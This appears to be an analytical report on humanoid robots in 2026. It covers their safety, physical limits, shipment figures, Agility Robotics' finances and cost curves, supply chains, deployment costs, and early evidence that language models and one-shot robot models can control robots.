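The new Digit is 1.81 meters tall and weighs 129 kilograms (284 pounds), according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026). If its center of mass is halfway up and drops to the floor, the fall releases about 1,140 joules, about as much as a 50-pound box dropped from five meters. On the same assumption, the G1, at 1.3 meters and 35 kilograms, releases only about 220 joules, so a laboratory that feels safe around a G1 has learned little about the risks of a full-sized humanoid.

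Motors can add to the danger. Brooks points out that a humanoid corrects a stumble by driving its legs hard, and if the correction fails, its metal limbs swing freely at high speed. He advises staying at least 3 meters from a full-sized humanoid while it walks.

Emergency stops on many machines cut the power, which could also make a humanoid fall. Digit's emergency stop keeps its motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. When the new model meets a safety situation it cannot interpret, it puts down its load and squats, according to Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*. Agility designed it to work near people without a barrier, which earlier Digits could not do.

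Other companies reduce the energy or avoid legs. 1X makes its home humanoid light and soft, but still excluded families with young children from its first trials. Wheels are cheaper than legs and keep a robot upright when the power fails, but they can't climb stairs. Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have wheels.

### Which limits better AI could relax

Some of these limits are physical laws, and others remain because engineers have not yet found a good design.

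| Part | Limit set by physics | Limit that engineering can move | What better AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Heat grows with the square of torque | Cooling, gearing, motor size | Choose postures and gaits that need less torque |
| Batteries | Each chemistry has a maximum energy per kilogram | Charging speed, battery life | Waste less energy in movement, search for new materials |
| Hands | Small motors produce little torque | Wear, cables, touch sensors | Do more with simple grippers and cameras |
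| Legs | A robot without power falls, and harder if it is larger | Weight, padding, safe stops | Fall less often and more gently |
| Gears and screws | Metal bends and wears under load | Finer machining, better lubrication | Correct for play by watching the hand |

Better control could bring the quickest gains, because a company can send new software to robots it has already sold. The Go2 that walked 10 kilometers was an ordinary commercial robot. The same approach should also work for a humanoid's arms. Holding a box 20 centimeters from the shoulder instead of 40 halves the torque the box puts on the shoulder and cuts the resulting motor heat to a quarter.

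AI can also help engineers design parts and write software. Inami and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for their training and onboard software. But design can improve a part only up to its physical limit. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that machines that move real loads cannot keep shrinking as computer chips did. Brooks thinks today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be. Even if AI made that fourfold reduction possible, it could happen only once, while the training compute of the largest AI models has grown about fourfold every year.

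AI can also shorten testing only partly. To check that a new hand survives a year's 5.3 million grasps, a laboratory that closes it once a second needs about two months. Laboratories can test several hands at once, but each hand still has to complete all its grasps. They can make the test harsher to speed up wear, and AI could help predict where a part will break. Even so, Agility found Digit's loose cable only after its robots had taken thousands of steps in real use.

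## Production, cost and deployment

A trained model with ten billion parameters fits in a file of about 20 gigabytes, which takes under three minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. Running the model requires chips, but each chip can serve many users. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release. Copying software to a robot is just as easy, but somebody has to build, ship, install and repair every robot that runs it. *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the planned capacity of Agility's factory in Salem, Oregon, at up to 10,000 humanoids a year, so building a million there would take a century at full capacity.

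### How many humanoids companies ship

The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The third-quarter total is about the same as the 16,000 installed in all of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026).

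Nobody keeps an official count of humanoid robot shipments, and estimates for the first half of 2026 differ widely. The figures below come from TechNode (2026), Counterpoint Research, The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*, Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

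| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Compared with a year earlier | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | 3.7 times | Over 97% |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | Almost 4 times | At least 86% (the top five makers) |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 5.3 times | 95% |
| A Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone | Not given | Not given |

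In all three counts that give a comparison, shipments were at least 3.7 times the previous year's level. Fourfold annual growth means doubling every six months, which is close to the pace at which language models' time horizons grow. That rate would be hard to sustain. IDC (2026) forecasts 510,000 shipments in 2030. If companies ship about 55,000 this year, the forecast implies growth of about 75 percent a year, or a doubling every 15 months.

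Near-term forecasts have been too low, though. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to sell around 28,000 humanoids in 2026. Counterpoint's worldwide count passed that figure by September, although Morgan Stanley's forecast excludes robots that companies make for their own use.

Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, ship about three quarters of the world's humanoids. Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025. Humanoids are still rare even in China, which made 12,800 of them that year, compared with 556,000 industrial robots, according to the Berlin research institute MERICS.

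Few of these humanoids do work that would replace a worker. In the first half of 2026, entertainment, data production and research made up more than 60 percent of Counterpoint's total. Manufacturing and logistics were 13 and 5 percent, or about 4,000 robots together. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent, but "commercial" probably includes robots that greet customers or perform at events.

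Shipments are therefore a poor measure of skill with objects. A robot that dances at a shopping center needs locomotion, which simulation already teaches well. Counterpoint predicted in January that logistics, manufacturing and car making would take 72 percent of installations in 2027, about four times the share that manufacturing and logistics had in early 2026. Such a shift would be a much better sign of progress than another doubling in the total. MERICS cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people.

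### What Agility's accounts show

Agility listed on the Nasdaq on November 5, 2026, which required it to publish its finances. The company has been announcing production plans for years, so it is a useful test of how quickly a factory leads to robots at work.

In 2023, Agility Robotics said its new factory could make hundreds of robots in its first year and eventually more than 10,000 a year. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the company planned to make hundreds, then thousands the year after. The investor Santosh Sankar analyzed the company's merger filing in *Agility Robotics* (2026) and put its total 2025 sales at $1.8 million, including $1.55 million from robots. One buyer paid about $210,000 per robot, and at that price Agility would have sold about seven that year.

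It also moved roughly $10 million worth of robots into its own fleet to work at customers' sites. Sankar thinks each cost well over $150,000 to build, so there were probably fewer than 70. Revenue from all services, including rentals, was $213,349, about what two robots would earn in a year at the price Agility now plans to charge. Nearly two thirds of its sales were to parties with a stake in the company.

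According to Demaitre (2026), in *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*, Agility co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors that safety was the biggest obstacle to adoption, so the factory was evidently not what held the company back.

Agility's next robot, the fifth-generation Digit, will reach its first customers in the first half of 2027. The company has a three-year contract for 1,000 of them, worth more than $300 million. According to GeekWire, the contract is with a single undisclosed customer and depends on Agility meeting certain milestones. The customer also receives rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service, which somewhat lowers the effective price.

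The contract brings in about $100,000 per robot per year, or $300,000 over its three years. Black calls it a mismatch that the annual figure is less than the $125,000 Agility spends on materials for a fourth-generation Digit, but the three-year total is more than twice that amount. However, Agility has to build the robots before it earns anything from them. The fifth generation will cost about $150,000 per robot in materials at first, so 1,000 robots require about $150 million up front. Sankar calculates that each robot takes about 21 months to earn back the cost of its materials. Agility raised $465 million from its listing, but it used about $100 million in cash in 2025.

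Customers who don't buy a Digit outright will pay about $8,500 a month. At that price, a robot that works one shift, five days a week, costs about $49 an hour. Sankar estimates that an hour of warehouse labor costs an employer $24 to $28 with benefits or agency fees. To match that, the robot has to work around 330 hours a month, or about two shifts a day.

This calculation assumes that the robot does as much work in an hour as a person. If Digit worked at half a person's speed, as MERICS reports for humanoids in Chinese factories, it would need 660 hours a month to break even. That is 22 hours a day, every day, which is more than Agility's target of 20. Doubling the robot's speed would reduce the break-even hours as much as halving the rent.

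### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law is the general form of this regularity: unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. In symbols,

C = C₀ · (1 − r)^d, where d = log₂(N/N₀)

Here C₀ is the cost after N₀ units, C is the cost after N units, d is the number of doublings from N₀ to N, and r is the learning rate, the share of the cost that each doubling removes.

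Suppose a company wants to cut a robot's materials from $125,000 to $30,000 and its learning rate is 20 percent. The cost has to fall to 24 percent of its starting value, so

d = ln(0.24) / ln(0.8) = 6.4

and the company has to multiply its cumulative output by 2^6.4, or about 84. If it had built 200 robots, it would need to reach about 17,000. The result depends heavily on the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Growth in cumulative output |
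|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5 | 12,000-fold |
| 15% | 8.8 | 440-fold |
| 20% | 6.4 | 84-fold |
| 25% | 5.0 | 31-fold |
| 30% | 4.0 | 16-fold |

Batteries are an encouraging precedent. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik of MIT found that lithium-ion cells became about 97 percent cheaper between 1991 and 2018, with a learning rate of about 20 percent, compared with roughly 15 percent for Ford's Model T. Industrial robots are a less encouraging precedent. Their average price fell by only about half between 1990 and 2005, or 4.5 percent a year, although the robots also got better.

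The cost of a humanoid may fall more slowly with cumulative output than the cost of a battery, because many of the robot's parts are already mature. Makers of cars, phones and tools have bought motors, cameras and battery cells by the million for years, so a few hundred thousand humanoids add little to the total. Suppose $25,000 of the $125,000 goes on parts whose prices no longer fall. To bring the total down to $30,000, the other $100,000 would have to fall to $5,000. At a 20 percent learning rate, that takes 13.4 doublings of cumulative output, or an increase of about 11,000 times.

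Redesigns also interrupt the decline in cost. The fifth-generation Digit will cost about 20 percent more in materials than the fourth because it's a bigger and more capable robot. While Ford made the Model T for 19 years, companies that replace their robot every two years gain skill quickly but keep returning to the high unit costs of early production.

Agility's cost targets for the new Digit are $75,000 at 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year, a fall of 24 percent for each doubling of annual output. This is ambitious but not absurd compared with how battery costs have fallen. Reaching the volume is the larger problem. Agility expects to have about 800 new Digits in use in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). If each lasts five years, as Agility assumes, the 25,000 in use in 2035 would all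 have been built since 2030, at an average of 5,000 a year. Even on its own schedule, then, Agility may not reach the 10,000 a year that its $30,000 target requires until after 2035. At 5,000 a year, the same cost curve gives about $40,000 per robot.

The industry as a whole could get there sooner if makers buy the same parts and learn from each other. Makers will have built roughly 75,000 humanoids by the end of 2026. If IDC's forecast for 2030 is right and growth is steady until then, the total would reach about 1.1 million, which is 3.9 doublings. At a 20 percent learning rate, a $125,000 robot would then cost about $52,000. The consulting firm McKinsey estimates that humanoids could compete widely with human labor at $20,000 to $50,000, so the robot would still cost slightly more than that range.

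That is a cost decline of about 20 percent a year, which is a good rate for a machine. It is much faster than the improvement in batteries' energy per kilogram but far slower than the growth in AI training compute.

Some humanoids, including 1X's home robot Neo, already sell for $20,000 or less, but they are smaller, lighter machines that cannot do Digit's job. Their low price doesn't mean that a robot able to lift 50 pounds for 20 hours a day will soon cost the same.

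### Screws, gears and magnets

Manufacturers have the least experience with the parts most specific to humanoids. A typical industrial robot arm has six joints, so the 556,000 industrial robots that China made in 2025 contained about 3.3 million joints. Half a million humanoids with 23 joints each would contain 11.5 million. Gear suppliers would have to expand severalfold to meet that demand, and even more if designers chose precision gears for every joint.

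Roller screws could be harder to get. Until recently manufacturers used them mostly in aircraft, machine tools and other products that sell in small numbers. If companies built half a million humanoids a year with ten screws each, they would need five million screws a year. Grinding the threads accurately is slow, so a supplier that wants to double its output has to buy more grinding machines and train people to run them. This takes time but doesn't require a scientific advance.

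The constraint on magnets is political. If each humanoid used 3 kilograms, half a million would use 1,500 tonnes, less than 1 percent of the world's output of neodymium magnets. But China makes roughly nine tenths of them. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for several rare-earth metals, including dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, and for magnets that contain them. Elon Musk said that month that the rule was affecting production of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus.

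Chinese manufacturers have their suppliers close by. The country's deep supply base for key components lowers costs, according to an article published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Agility buys about 75 percent of Digit's parts in the United States, according to Demaitre. This protects the company from some export controls but probably makes the robot more expensive.

Black reports that the US Federal Communications Commission has put Chinese robots on its import ban list. Since Chinese companies make almost all the world's humanoids, American customers will mostly have to wait for American factories. The ban protects those factories from Chinese competition at home, but it also divides the industry's production experience between the two countries. American makers will start with high costs while their Chinese competitors' costs fall.

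### From delivery to useful work

Besides materials, Agility expects to spend about $15,000 to deliver and install each new Digit and $15,000 a year to service it. The table below adds these costs to Agility's materials targets over a five-year life, assuming that installation and service don't get cheaper.

| Agility's cost over five years | At launch | At 1,000 robots a year | At 10,000 robots a year |
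|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | $150,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| Delivery and installation | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Service | $75,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Total | $240,000 | $165,000 | $120,000 |

Cutting the cost of materials by 80 percent only halves the total, which is a problem for forecasts of very cheap robot labor. *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), from the consulting firm Roland Berger, projects humanoids at $20,000 to $30,000 each and an operating cost of about $2 an hour. At Agility's service cost, even a robot that cost nothing to build would have to work 7,500 hours a year, or more than 20 hours every day, to get down to $2 an hour. Roland Berger's figure therefore depends on robots that need much less attention than Digit does. Better software could help by letting robots diagnose their own faults and recover from mistakes without a visit from an engineer.

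Safety requirements add to the setup work. O'Brien (2026), in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*, notes that factories usually have to fence off industrial robots from workers because the robots are large and fast. Humanoids were supposed to avoid this by working in spaces designed for people. But New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) reports that every Digit now in use works in a cage or a separate zone, because it cannot detect people. This removes much of a humanoid's advantage over a fixed robot arm, which is cheaper and cannot fall over.

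Agility designed the new Digit to work without a fence. Customers' safety officers and insurers may not accept this, because the safety standards for industrial robots were written for machines that can simply be switched off. The International Organization for Standardization is working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to keep their balance. New Market Pitch, an industry blog, estimates that approval is three to four years away, so the new Digit may be on sale for two years or more before the standard exists. Companies can still have individual sites inspected, and a Digit installation passed such an inspection in November 2025, but approving sites one at a time is slow.

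Some failures, like Digit's loose cable, appear only after long use. By June 2026 Digit robots had worked about 65,000 hours at nine sites, equivalent to nine robots working 20 hours a day for a year. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours would have appeared only six or seven times.

A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would accumulate another 65,000 hours in a little over three days. Rare faults appear much sooner in a larger fleet, but by then the company may have to repair a thousand robots. Faults caused by wear take just as long to appear, because each robot has to age. In 2025 Agility wrote down the value of its deployed equipment by $2.8 million. Sankar suspects the company was retiring older robots before the end of the five-year life it assumes for new ones.

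Homes will be harder to serve than warehouses. A company that sells a robot for $20,000 cannot spend $15,000 installing it and another $15,000 a year on repairs, so the robot has to work almost as soon as the owner unpacks it. It has to cope with a new kitchen without an engineer's help, and robots still lack the ability to transfer their skills like this. When 1X opened orders for its Neo robot in 2025, it partly addressed this by offering to have a remote operator take over chores the robot did not know.

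A home robot also works fewer hours, which raises its cost per hour. If Neo does an hour of useful chores a day for five years, its purchase price alone works out to about $11 an hour. Someone who hates housework may find that acceptable. 1X and Sunday Robotics were both selective about the homes in their first trials, so the results give little idea of how a humanoid would do in an average home.

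### Car factories and robots that build robots

Optimists reply that the world already has the factories it needs. Car makers build about 90 million vehicles a year, at around 1.5 tonnes each. One percent of that output by weight would be enough for 19 million humanoids of 70 kilograms. Electronics companies can make hundreds of millions of complicated products a year once a design is settled. Some of these manufacturers are already involved in humanoids. Tesla is developing Optimus, Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, and the electronics maker Foxconn led a group that put about $200 million into Agility's listing.

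The weight comparison shows that steel, aluminum and factory floor space won't be scarce. It leaves out the roller screws, precision gears and small hand motors, which a car plant does not make. Converting a plant also takes time. In 1941 Ford started building a plant at Willow Run, Michigan, to mass-produce bombers, and it took about three years to reach one an hour, even with wartime government funding. A humanoid is far simpler than a bomber, so its makers might be faster. But a company would be unwise to convert a car plant until it had a robot that would sell in large numbers and not be obsolete in two years.

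So conversion would probably do little to bring that robot closer, but it could greatly shorten the wait afterwards. A humanoid that could do most warehouse jobs would attract the money and engineers that now go into cars and phones, and output could then grow much faster than IDC's forecast of 75 percent a year. An optimist could also point out that companies quadrupled shipments in the past year, even though the robots are mostly useful for shows and research.

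The second part of the argument is that robots could build more robots. According to Counterpoint, Tesla and Figure both plan to use humanoids on their production lines. The potential labor savings can be estimated from Agility's factory, where the company expected to employ more than 500 people to make 10,000 robots a year. That is 20 robots per worker, or about 100 hours of work per robot. At $30 an hour, the labor costs $3,000 per robot, compared with $125,000 for materials, so replacing every worker in the assembly plant would barely change the price.

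Most of the labor is further up the supply chain, in the companies that grind the screws, wind the motors and refine the metals, and much of what Agility pays for materials covers their workers' wages. Robots would have to work throughout that chain to make humanoids much cheaper. The next generation of robots may be able to do some of the jobs, such as loading a grinding machine, but others need the kind of precision that is hardest for robots. Industrial robots have helped build other industrial robots for decades, and their price still fell by only a few percent a year.

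## Could general-purpose ability arrive suddenly?

Few of the humanoids shipped so far do useful work with their hands. A much better model could quickly change that, because a company can copy the model to every robot it has already sold.

### What would count as a breakthrough

Checking a prediction of a "sudden breakthrough" requires agreeing beforehand on what would count as one. A workable definition is that, within about a year, one model goes from failing most short household and factory tasks to completing most of them, in places it has not seen and with little or no new training.

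An independent group could turn this into a test by listing 100 tasks that each take a person less than five minutes. It would try every task once in each of 20 homes or workplaces that the developer had never visited, and allow the robot one demonstration or five minutes of recordings per task. The robot would pass a task if it succeeded in at least 18 of the 20 places and took no more than ten times as long as a person, the limit Benjie Holson set for his chores. A breakthrough would mean that the best model went from passing fewer than 20 tasks to more than 50 in 12 months. Other thresholds would work, as long as nobody changes them afterwards.

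Passing such a test would not put robots in most homes. A robot that fails one time in ten is not reliable enough for much paid work, and factories would still need years to build enough robots. Self-driving cars show how long this can take. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driver's license. A decade later Waymo had robotaxis in 11 cities, according to Understanding AI, but nobody could buy a fully self-driving car.

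### Learning a task from one demonstration

Language models provide the main precedent for a sudden gain in generality. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually had to train a language model on many examples of each new task. GPT-3 could often attempt a new task after reading one example in its prompt, without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Generalist AI's *Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a similar ability in GEN-1.5, the successor to GEN-1. GEN-1.5 outputs movements based on a 30-second memory of camera images and other sensor readings. To teach it a task, a person does the task once with handheld grippers and puts the recording, 3 to 12 seconds long, into the memory alongside what the robot is currently sensing. The model then attempts the task with the objects in front of it, without any change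 to its parameters.

Generalist AI tested this on ten short tasks, such as opening a zipper, unscrewing a jar lid and taking money out of a wallet.

| What GEN-1.5 received | Training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | None | 59%, average of ten tasks |
| One minute of recordings | 1 | 66.5%, on one task |
| Five minutes of recordings, about 50 demonstrations | 10 | 83%, average of ten tasks |

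Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of training steps to learn a new task. Ten training steps changed GEN-1.5's parameters by less than 0.15 percent, so the model probably already had most of what the tasks required.

The model could also use demonstrations unlike anything in its pretraining. A real robot could do a task from a recording made in a simulator, although the pretraining data contained no simulation. When the company put recordings of two tasks into the model's memory, the robot did one after the other and added the movements needed in between. In another test, the company trained the model on five minutes of a person sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. The robot then used a banana as a brush when given one, and when given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl.

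### How far the comparison with GPT-3 goes

Radical Ventures, which has invested in Generalist AI, reports that researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other laboratories called GEN-1.5 the "GPT-3 moment for robotics." The comparison is fair in one important way, because both models gained the ability to learn from examples through broad pretraining, without being trained specifically to do so. This supports the view that a model can learn something from large amounts of varied physical data that it can reuse on tasks it has not practiced.

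The success rates are much harder to compare. GPT-3 averaged about 45 percent with one example and up to 65 percent with about 100, across a broad range of language tests. GEN-1.5's 59 percent is an average over ten tasks that its developer chose. GPT-3 used its 100 examples without further training, while GEN-1.5 needed ten training steps to reach 83 percent.

GPT-3 was also an early step. ChatGPT followed two and a half years later, and it took longer still before language models could finish software tasks that take a professional hours. If robots progressed at the same pace, their equivalent of ChatGPT would arrive in early 2029. It might come sooner, because developers already have the chips to increase robot training compute a hundredfold, or later, because people have to record most of the data.

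It is also unclear whether GEN-1.5 crossed a threshold. Generalist AI had trained it continuously for over eight months, and its prediction error kept falling throughout. The training it needed for a new task shrank from hundreds of steps to tens, then to one, and the company tried no training steps only after that. This looks more like a steady decline that reached zero than a sudden jump in ability. Reaching zero could still make an abrupt difference for users, because anyone who can demonstrate a task could then teach it to a robot.

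It is also hard to show that a task is new to a model. Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, although it had not trained on that task. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, the company later found small amounts of relevant training data that might explain the result. Generalist AI searched descriptions of nearly 1.9 million scenes in its data and found nothing close to the dustpan trick, but such a search can miss scenes that were described differently. Generalist AI compares this kind of learning to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows."

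The ability could still be useful, because a model that has nearly learned most household movements would need only a reminder for each one. But success on ten tasks is weak evidence of how the model will do on tasks that the data covers poorly.

Skild AI reported a similar result about a week after GEN-1.5. Its S1 model can learn a new task up to ten minutes long from one video demonstration, according to Understanding AI. Two companies reaching the same ability at nearly the same time suggests that it comes more from the general approach than from one company's data. The ten-minute figure is for the longest task Skild described, so it is weak evidence of how well S1 does on a typical one.

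### Language models that move robots

Until recently, robot developers mostly used language models for planning. In its assessment of early 2026, Epoch AI expected off-the-shelf models to help robots understand instructions, decide where objects belong and keep track of progress. Robot models produced the movements.

In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do that job themselves. When the best model controlled the arm directly, it succeeded in 5.5 percent of attempts at simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. No model could get a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

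OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was very good. Astra chose the exact positions the gripper had to reach, without a robot model in between. It also briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark of two-armed tasks, ahead of models built specifically for robots.

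*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra beat 40 public robot models on 42 RoboDojo tasks, but its average success rate was only 22 percent. The older GPT-5.5 did much worse with the same connection to the robot, so the improvement came with the new model. When the team moved to a real robot, unsafe movements forced it to stop the trials.

Progress since then has been fast. In Ember-0, a real-robot test run by the robotics company XDOF, a model controls two arms and tries each of 16 tasks 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts and that, two months later, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent. With 480 attempts per model, chance could account for only a few points of that gain. The new model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt task in all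 143 attempts.

The most direct evidence for humanoids is a simulated test, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published on November 25. Each language model controlled a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practiced each of ten tasks five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then tried the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

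GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. The best model succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing any packages. But in 90 attempts across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine.

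This test comes close to the definition of a breakthrough in some respects, since the rooms were new and the practice was short. But it took place entirely in simulation, and the easy tasks depended more on working out the answer than on handling awkward objects. A household robot that can load a dishwasher would be more useful to its owner than one that can do a sum on an abacus.

新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a similar split on another simulated benchmark. Four leading language models beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and spatial judgment, but all four lost to a dedicated model at tasks such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

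### Two speeds of progress

The company Playground combines many robot benchmarks into one rating, which gives the odds that one model will score higher than another on the same benchmark. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares each leading model with π0, Physical Intelligence's model from 2024. For two years the leader's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months. Since September they have doubled about every five weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra's odds are about 100 to 1. Dedicated robot models are still improving at the slower rate.

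The five-week figure depends heavily on two releases. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days apart and together added 281 points. That raised the odds about fivefold, out of a roughly ninefold rise in three months. Odds can also keep rising after a model has mastered the easier benchmarks.

On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Progress sped up, but three months is too short to establish a trend.

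Language models control robots largely by writing code, and those that score better on coding tests usually have a higher robot rating. But the newest leading models have robot ratings far above what their coding scores predict, by 382 points in the case of GPT-6.2 Astra. Playground suspects this is because AI companies have started training their models specifically for robots, although it cannot confirm this from its public data.

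If Playground is right, part of the argument about scarce compute changes. Robot models have used about a hundredth as much training compute as the largest AI models because robot companies lacked the data to use more. A language model that controls a robot itself already benefits from the compute used to train it, so its developer only has to add the training it lacks in movement.

### The speed problem

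A person who sees a glass slipping tightens their grip within a fraction of a second, whereas a language model may take most of a minute to produce its next instruction.

The robot company Galbot measured the delay in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). In one test, GPT-6 Astra guided a simulated humanoid along an obstacle course for 30 seconds. This took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each:

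250 × 39.86 s = 9,965 s, or 2 hours and 46 minutes

The simulator paused during each call to the model, so the robot did not fall while the model responded. To control a real robot, the model would have to be about 330 times faster. Berman and colleagues found a similar gap by another method. Controlling a legged robot directly takes about 83 instructions a second, but language models produced 0.2 to 0.4.

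Stopping the clock also inflates the results because failures have no consequences. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 82 percent, when it was allowed ten times the usual number of steps. In both cases it had studied demonstrations beforehand. The usual limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, for which the model needed an average of 55 minutes of computing.

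The same team then tried GPT-6 Astra on eight real robots, without demonstrations and usually with an hour per attempt.

| Real-robot task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth with one type of arm | 2 of 4 |
| Finding things around a room on wheels | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

Extra time helped less on real robots. Some attempts ended when an arm pressed too hard on something and triggered its protective stop, and an overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers. On a G1 humanoid, the model spent about 90 percent of each run thinking, and one attempt at handling an object took over an hour.

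Faster chips and smaller models can reduce the time the robot spends thinking, but not the time it spends moving. If a 60-minute run contains 54 minutes of thinking and 6 of movement, thinking ten times faster shortens it to about 11 minutes, and thinking a hundred times faster to about 6.5. A tenfold gain would therefore remove most of the delay for tasks in which nothing happens while the robot waits.

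Food in a kitchen keeps cooking while a robot decides what to do. In a simulated apartment where the clock kept running, GPT-6 Astra watched an egg through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but by the time it had done so, about 90 seconds had passed and the egg was charred.

Developers can avoid some of the problem by having a small, fast network handle balance and grip while the language model makes corrections when needed. In Galbot's tests on ten RoboDojo tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 26 percent of attempts alone and 48 percent with Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which supplied 86 percent of the movements. On simpler single-arm tasks, GPT-6 Astra did slightly better alone, because π0.5's suggestions were often poor.

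Some researchers expect the division to last. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra was too slow and not reactive enough to take over all of robotics. It is also far too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would need a smaller model for when its internet connection drops. But Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thought one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement.

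Computing cost is a related obstacle. On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's data, the best language model succeeds in one attempt in ten. Each attempt takes about 3 minutes and $11.50 of computing, so each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115. Playground projects that, if the recent pace holds for a year, the model will complete nine in ten, at about $12 each. Even then, a few minutes of work would cost as much as half an hour of warehouse labor, so the price of computing has to fall as well.

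### AI that does robotics research

A language model could also speed up robotics without controlling a robot. In August 2026, a few weeks before GPT-6 Astra, Amelia Michael argued in a blog post that this could make robot scaling trends misleading.

Progress in language models has barely affected robots. Robot models contain a language model, but usually a small and old one. Physical Intelligence's π0 used one with three billion parameters, and Figure's Helix used one with seven billion. These could already recognize a cup or understand an instruction, so a better one did not make the robot's hands more skillful. Companies have improved their robots mainly by collecting more of their own data.

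A sufficiently capable AI model could change the method used to train robots. Michael suggested that it might build much more realistic simulators, infer movements from the enormous amount of existing video, or invent a better way to train. None of these would necessarily need much new real-world data. A scaling law describes how one method improves as its inputs grow, so extrapolating from it would underestimate progress if a better method replaced that one.

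The logic is sound, and there is a precedent in locomotion, where SuperMimic matched or beat an earlier system while using about 7,000 times fewer GPU-hours. But this shows only that a jump is possible, and Michael herself had caveats about how likely one is. Skilled robots might require data that people can only collect slowly in the real world. A possible sign of this is that coding agents had been very useful in neighboring fields but had not dramatically sped up robotics. She also thought ordinary scaling might produce human-level robots first, so that help from general AI models would hardly matter.

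She had written that new language models did not have a dramatic effect on robotics, but GPT-6 Astra soon did. It did so by controlling robots, but the evidence that AI can remove the need for real-world data is much weaker.

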